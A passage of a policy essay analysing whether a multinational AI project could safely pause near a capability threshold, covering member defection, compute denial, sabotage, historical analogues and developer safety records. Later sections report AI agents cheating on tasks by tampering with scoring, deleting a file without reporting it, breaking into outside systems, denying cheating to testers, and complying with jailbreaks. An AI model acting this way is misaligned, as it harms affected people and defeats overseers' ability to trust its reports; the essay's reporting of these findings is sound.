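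These numbers are based on the national program carrying the same 15% risk as any other racing program. If it instead took fewer precautions, raising the risk to 30% but also gaining more speed, a member level with the others would prefer to pause once C is above 0.6, rather than 1.6. The first and third premises of the argument against pausing are therefore in tension, because the more reckless the national program would be, the less a government that understood the risk would gain by starting it. The objection is strongest when a government underestimates the danger or fears domination more than catastrophe.

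Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the danger they perceive. They argue that perceived danger has risen since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes, although they think competition still dominates. Founding an institute is easy compared with giving up a lead, so this is modest evidence about how a government would behave in the dispute.

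People may not weigh the danger as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind were also more likely to take the risk.

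The effect of falling behind came from an exploratory analysis, done after both preregistered hypotheses had failed. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone. Still, if governments react similarly, an unhappy member might care more about a rival's latest move than about the project's estimate of the risk.

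### A project with several members

If each of the nine member governments had an independent 5% chance of leaving, the chance that at least one left would be 37%. The member most likely to leave is the one that fears a catastrophe least or wants the prize most, so the most extreme view matters more than the average one. Real decisions would not be independent, since one departure could prompt others or frighten the rest into staying. Only a member able to build frontier AI alone counts towards x. Extra rivals also tend to make everyone hurry, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds for companies.

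Economists who study environmental treaties with many members ask whether any member would gain by leaving and whether any outsider would gain by joining. The answers are often dismal, which *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) attributes to free riding. A country outside a climate treaty benefits from the members' emissions cuts without making any itself. A country that left a joint AI project would likewise benefit from the others' pause, because they would not be overtaking it. But a single capable national program could undo most of what an AI pause achieves, whereas a climate treaty loses only part of its effect when a small country leaves.

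Two-player models also treat the remaining members as one player who decides instantly. In reality, they would have to agree on whether to restart, offer concessions or punish the country that left. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a model of how countries come to sign agreements, makes the same simplification and acknowledges that it leaves out a coalition's internal politics. Its members divide the gains once, when they sign, and never revisit the division. The paper identifies this as the first assumption to relax among those behind treating a coalition as one player. The omission is serious for a joint project because the obvious response to a threat to leave is to renegotiate.

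According to the same paper, a member who cannot leave can still fail to honor the agreement. An unhappy government might keep its seat while holding back staff, delaying votes or building data centers at home. This could be worse for the other members than if it left openly, because they would keep sharing their models with it.

Finke expects reputational damage to be the main deterrent to breaking an AI agreement if the other parties have no technical means of stopping a country's AI development. The extent of that damage depends partly on whether leaving is legal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, so a departing member might also be breaking the treaty. This rule is unlikely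 to stop a determined government. North Korea has nuclear weapons even though, as Finke points out, the United Nations does not recognize its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 is the closest historical case of rivals halting a dangerous technology and then resuming it. Burr and Montford recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that Eisenhower offered in August 1958 to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three hurried through a last round of tests before negotiations on a permanent ban opened at the end of October. The talks then stalled over how to verify a ban, and the Pentagon constantly pressed to resume testing.

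The moratorium was based on separate statements with different terms. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test unless the Western powers did, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests*. That December, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume testing, but he promised to announce any resumption first. The United States continued weapons research and laboratory work throughout the moratorium.

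On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on September 1. The State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret American intelligence estimate written a few days later, found both military and political reasons. The Soviet armed forces had a growing list of weapons they wanted to test, and work on missile defenses was probably the most urgent. Soviet leaders also wanted to frighten the West, which was standing firm in the Berlin crisis, into making concessions. The analysts thought Moscow had decided in late July, when preparations at the test site had already been under way for many months.

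This history gives the first premise some support. Technical pressure to resume grew as the halt went on, so the halt helped bring about its own end. One side prepared to resume while it was still officially observing the halt, and in the models, that kind of secrecy weakens restraint. France, which was outside the halt, also gave the Soviet Union an excuse by setting off four bombs in the Sahara. Time reported that the Soviet statement put much of the blame on France.

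On September 5, less than a week after the Soviet announcement, Kennedy (1961) announced in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* that he had ordered underground testing to resume. The tests began in the middle of the month, but the United States waited until the spring of 1962 to test in the atmosphere. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing benefits countries less than they think, partly because it makes their opponents more likely to race. By Burr and Montford's count, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, which averages over 50 a year even across the four years from 1959 to 1962. Those two countries and Britain had together averaged about 39 atmospheric tests a year from 1953 to 1958. The moratorium may therefore have postponed tests without preventing many,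 although the crises over Berlin and Cuba might have driven up the numbers anyway.

The case is weaker evidence on the central question of self-interest. Nuclear tests spread fallout and worsened the arms race, but the Soviet leaders could resume them without a serious risk of destroying their own country. They also had no joint project to leave, and they had never shut down their own rival program. The collapse was not permanent, since the three powers signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground testing, which let them avoid the argument over inspections.

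### Japan and the whaling commission

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission shows that a country can leave a joint body over a halt without racing afterwards. The commission agreed in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan opposed the ban for decades and kept hunting in the Antarctic under an exemption for scientific research. In September 2018 the commission rejected Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, and in December Japan announced that it would leave.

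Japan's withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission took effect on June 30, 2019, and commercial whaling began the next day. But the government had said it would limit the hunt to Japan's territorial waters and exclusive economic zone, with catch limits calculated by the commission's method. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where its legal basis had been the whaling convention's exemption for research, which it gave up by leaving.

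The dispute over the halt clearly caused Japan's departure, so this case fits that part of the premise better than the Soviet case does. Japan's hunt then became smaller and more local. On leaving, Japan lost a legal right that came with membership, much as a country leaving a joint AI project might lose access to shared data centers.

Japan had little to gain from rushing, however, because whaling gives no advantage to the country that comes first and few people in Japan still eat much whale. A country that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would have a great deal to gain. Japan's example is still a reason to estimate the chance of leaving and the chance of racing separately. If a member had a 40% chance of leaving over a pause, and half of such departures led to a slow or limited program rather than a race, the chance of a race would be 20%. That figure doesn't account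 for whether the country could win.

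## What a departing member could build, and whether the others could stop it

A departing member that wants to race would need compute, model weights, research knowledge, staff and energy for its national program. It could take some of these much more easily than others.

A departing member would keep the data centers on its own territory and the power plants that supply them, but lose access to the project's data centers abroad. Model weights are files, so it would either have a usable copy or not. Knowledge would be the hardest thing to withhold, because the country's scientists would remember how the project trained its models. It is less certain to keep its staff, because some citizens may refuse their government's call to return home, and foreign colleagues may not want to work for a single country. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the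 skills for this research, so losing even a few hundred could hurt its program.

Weights can partly make up for missing staff, because a model near the threshold could do much of the research itself. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to halt before such models exist. Once they exist, limits on training are no longer enough, because a model could find algorithms that need less hardware. A joint project that paused near the threshold would already have such a model. A member that left with a working copy would start where the project paused, and the danger would depend on how quickly it could go further.

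### Three possible departures

According to Forethought's critique of Plan A, the plan assumes that just before the US–China deal, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute, China has 8% and all other countries together have 12%. A middle-sized member would have only part of that 12%, so even 2% would be a generous guess for its share.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a more recent median estimate that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, into China by the end of 2025. That was roughly a third of the country's total, which implies about 2 million H100-equivalents in all. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that an American national project could assemble about 27 million. That figure includes future purchases, so it exaggerates the present difference, but the difference is certainly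 large.

The gap between the models is much smaller. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they thought the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress. If so, China might take much longer to overtake the American models than to catch up with them.

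Membership of a joint project would remove most of that gap before anyone left, making each member a more capable rival. Forethought makes a similar objection to Plan A, arguing that China would get access to published American research and build up its compute, and so would be in a much stronger position if the deal then collapsed.

The AI Futures Project's numbers allow a rough comparison of the three departures. Its scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, with around half of them used for AI research. Forethought estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, about five times faster. Suppose that a program with 100 million chips could get from the threshold to superintelligence in one year. On Forethought's estimate, a program with C million chips would then need about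 (100/C)^0.7 years. The table assumes that a departing member puts all its chips into its national program, and that the other countries could do the same if they gave up the pause.

| Departing member | Chips (millions) | Time the national program needs | How long the others could keep pausing and still finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160 | 9 months | They would finish second even if they restarted at once |
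| United States, with half its chips disabled | 80 | 14 months | They would still finish second |
| China | 16 | 3.6 years | Almost 3 years |
| Middle-sized member with 2% | 4 | 9.5 years | Almost 9 years |

These times are illustrative, and those for small programs are probably too long, since ideas leak and countries can buy or make more chips. But the differences between the times are large enough to matter. Neither China nor a middle-sized member would make much progress during a pause of a few months, though China could finish during a five-year pause. The United States could finish during any pause longer than about nine months, and the other countries have too little compute to overtake it. Whether the second premise holds therefore depends mostly on which country leaves. It is weakest for the middle-sized members, which make up most of the founding group in the Intelsat-style design.

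### If the country with half the data centers leaves

Forethought's Intelsat-style design includes four denial measures. Two are meant specifically for an American departure, in case the United States builds AGI with its partners and then takes full control of the data centers.

The leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centers. These would probably work well against a middle-sized host, which would have few data centers and little power to resist. But the United States would control the buildings, the electricity and the surrounding territory, and would choose when to leave, so the others would have to act before it could secure the sites. The design doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. Allowing this would let a single government shut down the whole project over an unrelated quarrel, while requiring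 several founders to agree might delay a shutdown until it was too late.

The switches would also cover only the project's own data centers. The United States has many other AI chips, and most of them belong to a few large companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A government in a hurry could requisition those chips. On the table's assumptions, disabling half of all American chips would delay the national program by only about five months. Making the program take two years would require disabling more than three-quarters of them.

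**Split weights.** The project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt them. If the United States left, the other eight could still recover the model, but the United States could not. However, anyone running the model has to decrypt it at least inside the chips, and half of the project's chips would be in the United States. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

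A country that lost the weights could also train the model again. Epoch AI calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. If the paused model had taken 10^29 operations to train, an American program of that size could repeat the training in about a month. China, with the 2 million chips it had at the end of 2025, would need about 15 months, and a middle-sized member with 500,000 would need five years. Splitting the weights would therefore hold back the countries with the least compute most.

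Half of the project's compute would be in data centers in the United States and half in the eight other founding countries, so a US program that broke away would immediately lose the half abroad. But smaller members would also have more compute to take if they left. If the eight shared their half equally, each would host about 6% of the project's compute, which could be several times what it would have had alone.

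**Exclusion from AI trade.** Countries that train frontier models without permission would lose access to chips, the project's models and trade in AI products. This could be a powerful threat, because so few companies make the most advanced chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share made by Taiwan's TSMC at about 90%. The founding members also include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines needed to print the smallest circuits.

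An embargo on the United States would stop new chips from arriving but leave the installed ones running, so a program that needed nine months could finish before the shortage mattered. The remaining members also probably could not enforce an embargo without help from outside the founding group. They would need Taiwan, which the design leaves out of that group and which depends heavily on American military support. China, also outside the group, might be more willing to take part, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing for key data center components.

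The remaining members would also have trouble agreeing to act. The draft treaty lists enforcement as a major decision, which the United States can block for as long as it keeps its votes. The draft doesn't provide for the switches or the split weights, although the proposal it accompanies relies on both. To restrain the United States with these measures, the founders would have to write them into the treaty and let the other members use them without American consent.

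Forethought also lists threats that other countries might make to get the United States to join a joint project. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects or close their markets. Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or even war. Forethought admits that many of these threats sound far-fetched today, but it expects governments to act very differently if they believe superintelligence is close. The milder threats could also make an American government more reluctant to leave, even if they would not stop a national program that had already begun.

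### An embargo on China

Trade measures have a longer record against China, because the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips for years. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled in, so many chips get past the controls. China still has far less compute than the United States. If smuggling raised its total by half, as the median estimate implies, then by the AI Futures Project's rule Chinese development would be about a third faster, which is a meaningful gain but not enough to catch up with the United States.

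China is also trying to replace foreign chips. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a planned network, targeted for 2028, in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese. Limited domestic chip production could delay it. A joint project that expected China to leave would have more leverage before the network existed than after.

Governments may also stop enforcing their own controls. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group describes American policy as a choice between bargaining with China over technology and strict enforcement, and thinks something in between is more likely. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove controls on its chips. Companies in a joint project's member countries would have similar reasons to keep selling to a country with a large market after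 it left the project.

### Plan A and the hidden chips

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would each have to prevent the other from breaking away, so the problem is similar to a joint project's.

The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. All known chips would go into data centers that both sides could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China ran a secret program on the other 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo makes a similar case to Rodriguez and Cox. He argues that about 99% of AI compute is in data centers large enough to declare, and that a program on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

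The underlying estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. This is an 80% interval and assumes that both governments act competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors discover the program later.

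The estimate of more than a decade depends on several other assumptions. The scenario's secret Chinese program has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the roughly 100 million used for AI research worldwide. Readers of AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the program would need ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one. The reply was that compute drives most progress and the secret program would have little of it. The open programs would also improve mainly by adding compute, so they would produce fewer new algorithms for the secret program to copy.

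The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can automate programming. *Additional research for Plan A* says secret programs become much more worrying if the deal starts when AI is already speeding up its own development. A joint project that paused near the threshold would start from this more worrying position. The paper also says that the team had differing intuitions about secret programs and remains substantially uncertain.

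The estimate is about a government that cheats while pretending to comply. A departing member would not need to hide its chips, so China, if it left, could use its whole 8% instead of a fraction of 1%. Plan A is therefore reassuring about secret programs but says much less about a country that leaves openly.

Plan A relies on the threat to destroy compute if a country openly breaches the deal. As Forethought describes it, almost all American data centers would be in Mongolia, and their chips would need regular permission from China to keep running. Chinese data centers would be in Canada, under American control in the same way. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the aim is to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal. The Intelsat-style design would instead put half of the project's compute in the United States, which might not join otherwise, even though it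 would be the hardest country to stop.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work in time. Compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. A breakaway would proceed about 25 times faster in 2033 than before the deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year before the deal might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If inspectors needed several days to confirm a breach, they might be too late.

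More countries would make this even harder. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers would have to be within China's reach and some within America's. The United States could no longer disable all of them alone and would have to trust China to disable the rest. A joint project with nine founders would have to arrange even more of these relationships.

The host countries might also refuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes an objection that Canadian voters would never let China build thousands of data centers there, especially if Canada was chosen because it was a soft target. He thinks money could overcome this objection. It would still be a strange thing to ask of voters, since the plan works only if another country can destroy the data centers built on their land.

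Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that inspections can reveal a breach but cannot give a government a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders, technology and relative power change. This objection fits the dispute over a pause well, because the departing member would announce that it was leaving and the others would still have to decide how to respond.

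### A treaty that starts further back

Scher and colleagues would halt development much earlier. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than the AI company DeepSeek needed for its R1 model, released in early 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because progress could otherwise continue on the permitted hardware.

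The coalition would first restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If one of these countries still worked towards superintelligence, the members would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its program. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Inspections can detect secret violations but can't stop a member from openly breaking the treaty, so a member that did so would face the same responses.

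This would probably be enough to stop a middle-sized country. The coalition would control almost all the chips and the factories, and it would have years of warning because the violator would have so far to go. It is much less clear who could stop the United States or China. They are the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues rely on those two countries to bring in or suppress everyone else. If either left, the other would have to confront a superpower with the support of a weaker coalition.

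The early halt has an advantage over a joint project because a country that leaves the treaty still needs several years of development to get near the threshold, while a country that leaves a joint project has just helped to build a model at that level.

The treaty lets existing chips keep running, so a country could break out fairly quickly, as Scher and colleagues recognize. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. A reader proposed something similar in response to Plan A, and AI Futures Project replied that the idea might be as good as its own plan or better. The main drawback it saw was that a secret program with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had any.

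A joint project would need its chips for safety research during the pause, so it could hardly destroy them, but it could stop adding to them. Forethought leans towards such a plan, in which countries ban new data centers and chip factories and then improve AI slowly through better software. A breakaway program would then have much less compute to exploit. The main drawback is that improving AI through software is probably less safe than adding compute. It may produce models whose reasoning people can't read, while larger models of the present type could be easier to supervise. Software advances are also more likely than hardware to leak to secret programs.

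### The first defector's head start

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that, under all these designs, an agreement's stability depends on the head start the first country to defect would get. If the others can respond before it gains a decisive advantage, breaking the agreement brings little benefit. Gan's seven-month figure for equally capable countries is one example of this condition.

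Denial measures can therefore help without stopping a national program completely. If China left, the others would already have time to wait, and delaying its program by a few months would give them more. If the United States left, the same delay might still leave them behind. On the table's assumptions, they would have to disable three-quarters of its chips just to match it.

A country that meant to leave could also add to its head start by buying chips, copying documents and bringing staff home for months before it said anything. The remaining members should watch for these signs during the dispute, while they can still negotiate, and agree beforehand which measures would take effect automatically.

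### Sabotage

If trade measures are too slow, the remaining members might try to sabotage the national program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to do this whenever a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own, and think it would be relatively easy. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

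Forethought points out that threatening to destroy a breakaway program's data centers differs from nuclear deterrence. A country refrains from a nuclear attack because it expects one in return. If the same reasoning applied to data centers, each country would leave the other's alone for fear of losing its own, and the breakaway program would go ahead undisturbed. The threat works only if the other countries fear an intelligence explosion enough to give up their own compute to prevent one.

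Stopping a departing member would also require more destruction as time passed. In Plan A, destroying data centers would not be enough by the late 2030s, because a country with chip factories and many robots could quickly replace them. The two sides would have to destroy the factories and robots too, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought thinks it unlikely that any government would do this. It suggests, among other options, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers of a country that breaks the deal, without waiting for human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but it would also remove the people who might notice a false alarm.

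Vulnerable data centers could make a crisis more dangerous. If two countries can each disable the other's data centers, whichever acts first keeps its own program running, at least for a while, so a government that suspects an attack is coming has a reason to strike first. A member thinking of leaving might disable the others' data centers as it leaves, which would turn a dispute about a pause into something close to war.

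An attack on American or Chinese data centers could lead to retaliation with conventional or even nuclear weapons. The Netherlands could not retaliate like that, but the other members could cut off its supply of chips without attacking anyone. Members would therefore have the most reason to sabotage the countries most able to retaliate. Sabotage would be hard to justify for a small reduction in AI risk. The earlier break-even calculation also leaves out the risk of war, which members would have to count as a downside of pausing if they expected to respond to a departure with force.

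### Centrifuge designs and cheaper training

Knowledge is harder to contain than chips and factories, and it can leave a joint project even when every member stays, as happened with Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together for enriching uranium, and Urenco became their joint company. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. In 1974 he helped translate documents about an advanced German centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about suppliers.

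Pakistan used the designs to build its own enrichment plant. It bought many of the parts from European companies, because governments were slow to tighten export controls. Pakistan could probably build a nuclear weapon by the mid-1980s, about a decade after Khan went home. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

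One man with limited access saved Pakistan years of research. A departing member of a joint AI project could have hundreds of scientists with full access, and the others could not make them forget what they had learned. But Pakistan still needed about ten years, because it had to build the plant and learn to run it. A middle-sized member with few chips would be in a similar position. The United States would already have the data centers, so it could use the knowledge at once. As with the later sales, a departing member could also pass on what it knew to countries that had never joined.

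Better algorithms gradually weaken any control over chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute it needed would have enough after about two years without adding any chips. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2.

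The largest successful training run on chips spread across different locations has so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model kept falling by a factor of three every year, a run of that size could match today's frontier models in a little over six years.

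This trend would hardly affect a pause of a few months. Over five years, though, it would cut the compute a national program needed by a factor of more than 200, more than enough to cancel a middle-sized member's disadvantage. The actual decline would probably be slower, because it has depended on researchers all over the world and most of the project's members would have stopped this work. It would be slower still if they also stopped publishing ideas that the departing member could use.

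## Whether the national program would be less safe

Leaving domination aside, a pause can backfire only if k, the risk from a national program at the threshold, is higher than the risk from the joint project continuing. There are several reasons to expect it would be. Safety researchers might stay behind, secrecy might exclude outside reviewers, a country in a race might cut corners, and no other member could veto a dangerous decision. These reasons apply more to some countries than to others. If the United States left, for example, it would probably keep most of its safety researchers, but it would no longer face the other members' vetoes.

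A member country that left with a working copy of the project's model would be as safe as the project on the first day. It would have the same model with the same flaws, and its scientists would know the same methods for training and monitoring it. The two programs would differ in safety only as the country trained new models and ran them under its own rules.

### How much developers differ today

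The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. With an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.88 and 0.87. Three companies failed: xAI from the United States (0.65), DeepSeek from China (0.47) and Mistral from France (0.33).

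The five American-owned companies' grades average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies' average 0.74. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between those averages, and two of the Chinese companies did better than xAI. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish and promise. None of the three failing companies answered the institute's survey, so part of the difference may reflect how open the companies are. The reviewers attribute the Chinese companies' grades largely to China's regulations and only slightly to the companies' own initiative. That is mildly encouraging about national programs, since it suggests that a government can raise a developer's standards if it wants to.

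American government tests of Chinese models show a wide gap, though mostly in a different kind of safety, resistance to hijacking and misuse. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Some of the tests involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

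These tests measured how well a model resists attackers. A model that strangers can easily misuse might still do what its developers want, so the results are weak evidence about loss of control. The models are also more than a year old. CAISI was not neutral, because it did the work under a White House plan for American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

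The more recent government tests help even less. In July, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they did not compare the two sets of safeguards. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, but it measured capability and cost rather than safeguards.

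Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched on December 1, 2026, is more relevant to the question. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the benchmark's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

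The table combines rates from Gray Swan with rates from an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
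| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers are American, and the worst rate is almost 80 times the best. Google alone has rates of both 8.0% and 62.8%. Open models from Z.ai and Moonshot also did badly, as did one from the American chipmaker Nvidia. A developer's country is therefore a poor guide to how its agents behave. An American national program could use OpenAI's methods or xAI's, and a government in a hurry might pick its developer for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

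A low rate of cheating does not rule out rarer and worse behavior, and a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Still, differences this large between models from one company suggest that a program's safety can change a lot in a short time. Neither the national program nor the joint project would be limited to the level of safety it started with.

### Where the safety researchers are

Staffing would make a national program less safe only if most safety researchers lived outside the departing country or refused to work for it. In one part of its index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on their plans and technical research for preventing existential catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six failed. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco,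 and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

If the United States left, the shortage of safety researchers would probably be worse in what remained of the joint project. Among the smaller founders, Britain would be fairly well placed because it has many of DeepMind's researchers and a government institute that tests frontier models. Canada has a strong academic group in Montreal. A lack of safety researchers is a much stronger objection to a breakaway program in a country like the Netherlands or New Zealand, but neither could get far alone with the chips it has.

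Researchers might also refuse to take part. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing a petition is much easier than giving up a job, so few of them might refuse. Those who did would mostly be the people most worried about the danger. Their colleagues would carry on, and the program could become less safe without its most careful staff.

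### Who would check the work

Outside reviewers make a project safer if they find problems that insiders miss. Recently, for example, Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. It found a fourth only while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. METR's public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases so far in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping the task and some form of deception.

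Government testers have found similar problems. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models cheated in the institute's cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

However, developers can limit what reviewers see. After OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate but limited them to the week from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the first signs of trouble appeared well before the attack.

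A national program would probably be more secretive than these companies, but so would the joint project. The Intelsat-style design calls for very strong information security to keep other countries from stealing the weights. Independent nonprofits might see little of either program. But the joint project's own reviewers would come from several governments, so no single minister could silence them all. A national program could still let in its own country's institutes. CAISI could inspect an American program, but it belongs to the Commerce Department and would be reviewing its own government's most important project.

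### Hurry

Skipping precautions can tempt a country that is racing only if it saves time. Safety scores for today's companies do not show that falling behind makes a developer careless. The three companies with the highest scores also make the strongest models, and DeepSeek, which is months behind, has one of the lowest scores, but rich companies can afford more of both capability and safety.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and some cited competitors as a reason. A country that left the joint project might face the same kind of pressure for as long as the race lasted. It might also put military uses first. Forethought lists less pressure to develop dangerous military applications as an advantage of a joint project over an American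 one.

The national program might also be careless because a government that leaves over a pause probably takes the danger lightly. But if the joint project skips the pause to keep that government from leaving, it has already given in to the same view. The other members could still insist on better monitoring or a slower pace, unless the unhappy member threatened to leave over those too. How much safer the joint project would be therefore depends partly on how much the others give in.

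Governments may also exaggerate how reckless they would be. Forethought suggests that democracies outside an American project could threaten to cut corners and race faster, or to sell model weights to China, to win a share in a joint project. A member that wanted to block a pause could make the same threats, and the other members would have to work out whether it meant them or was only bargaining.

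### Vetoes and bureaucracy

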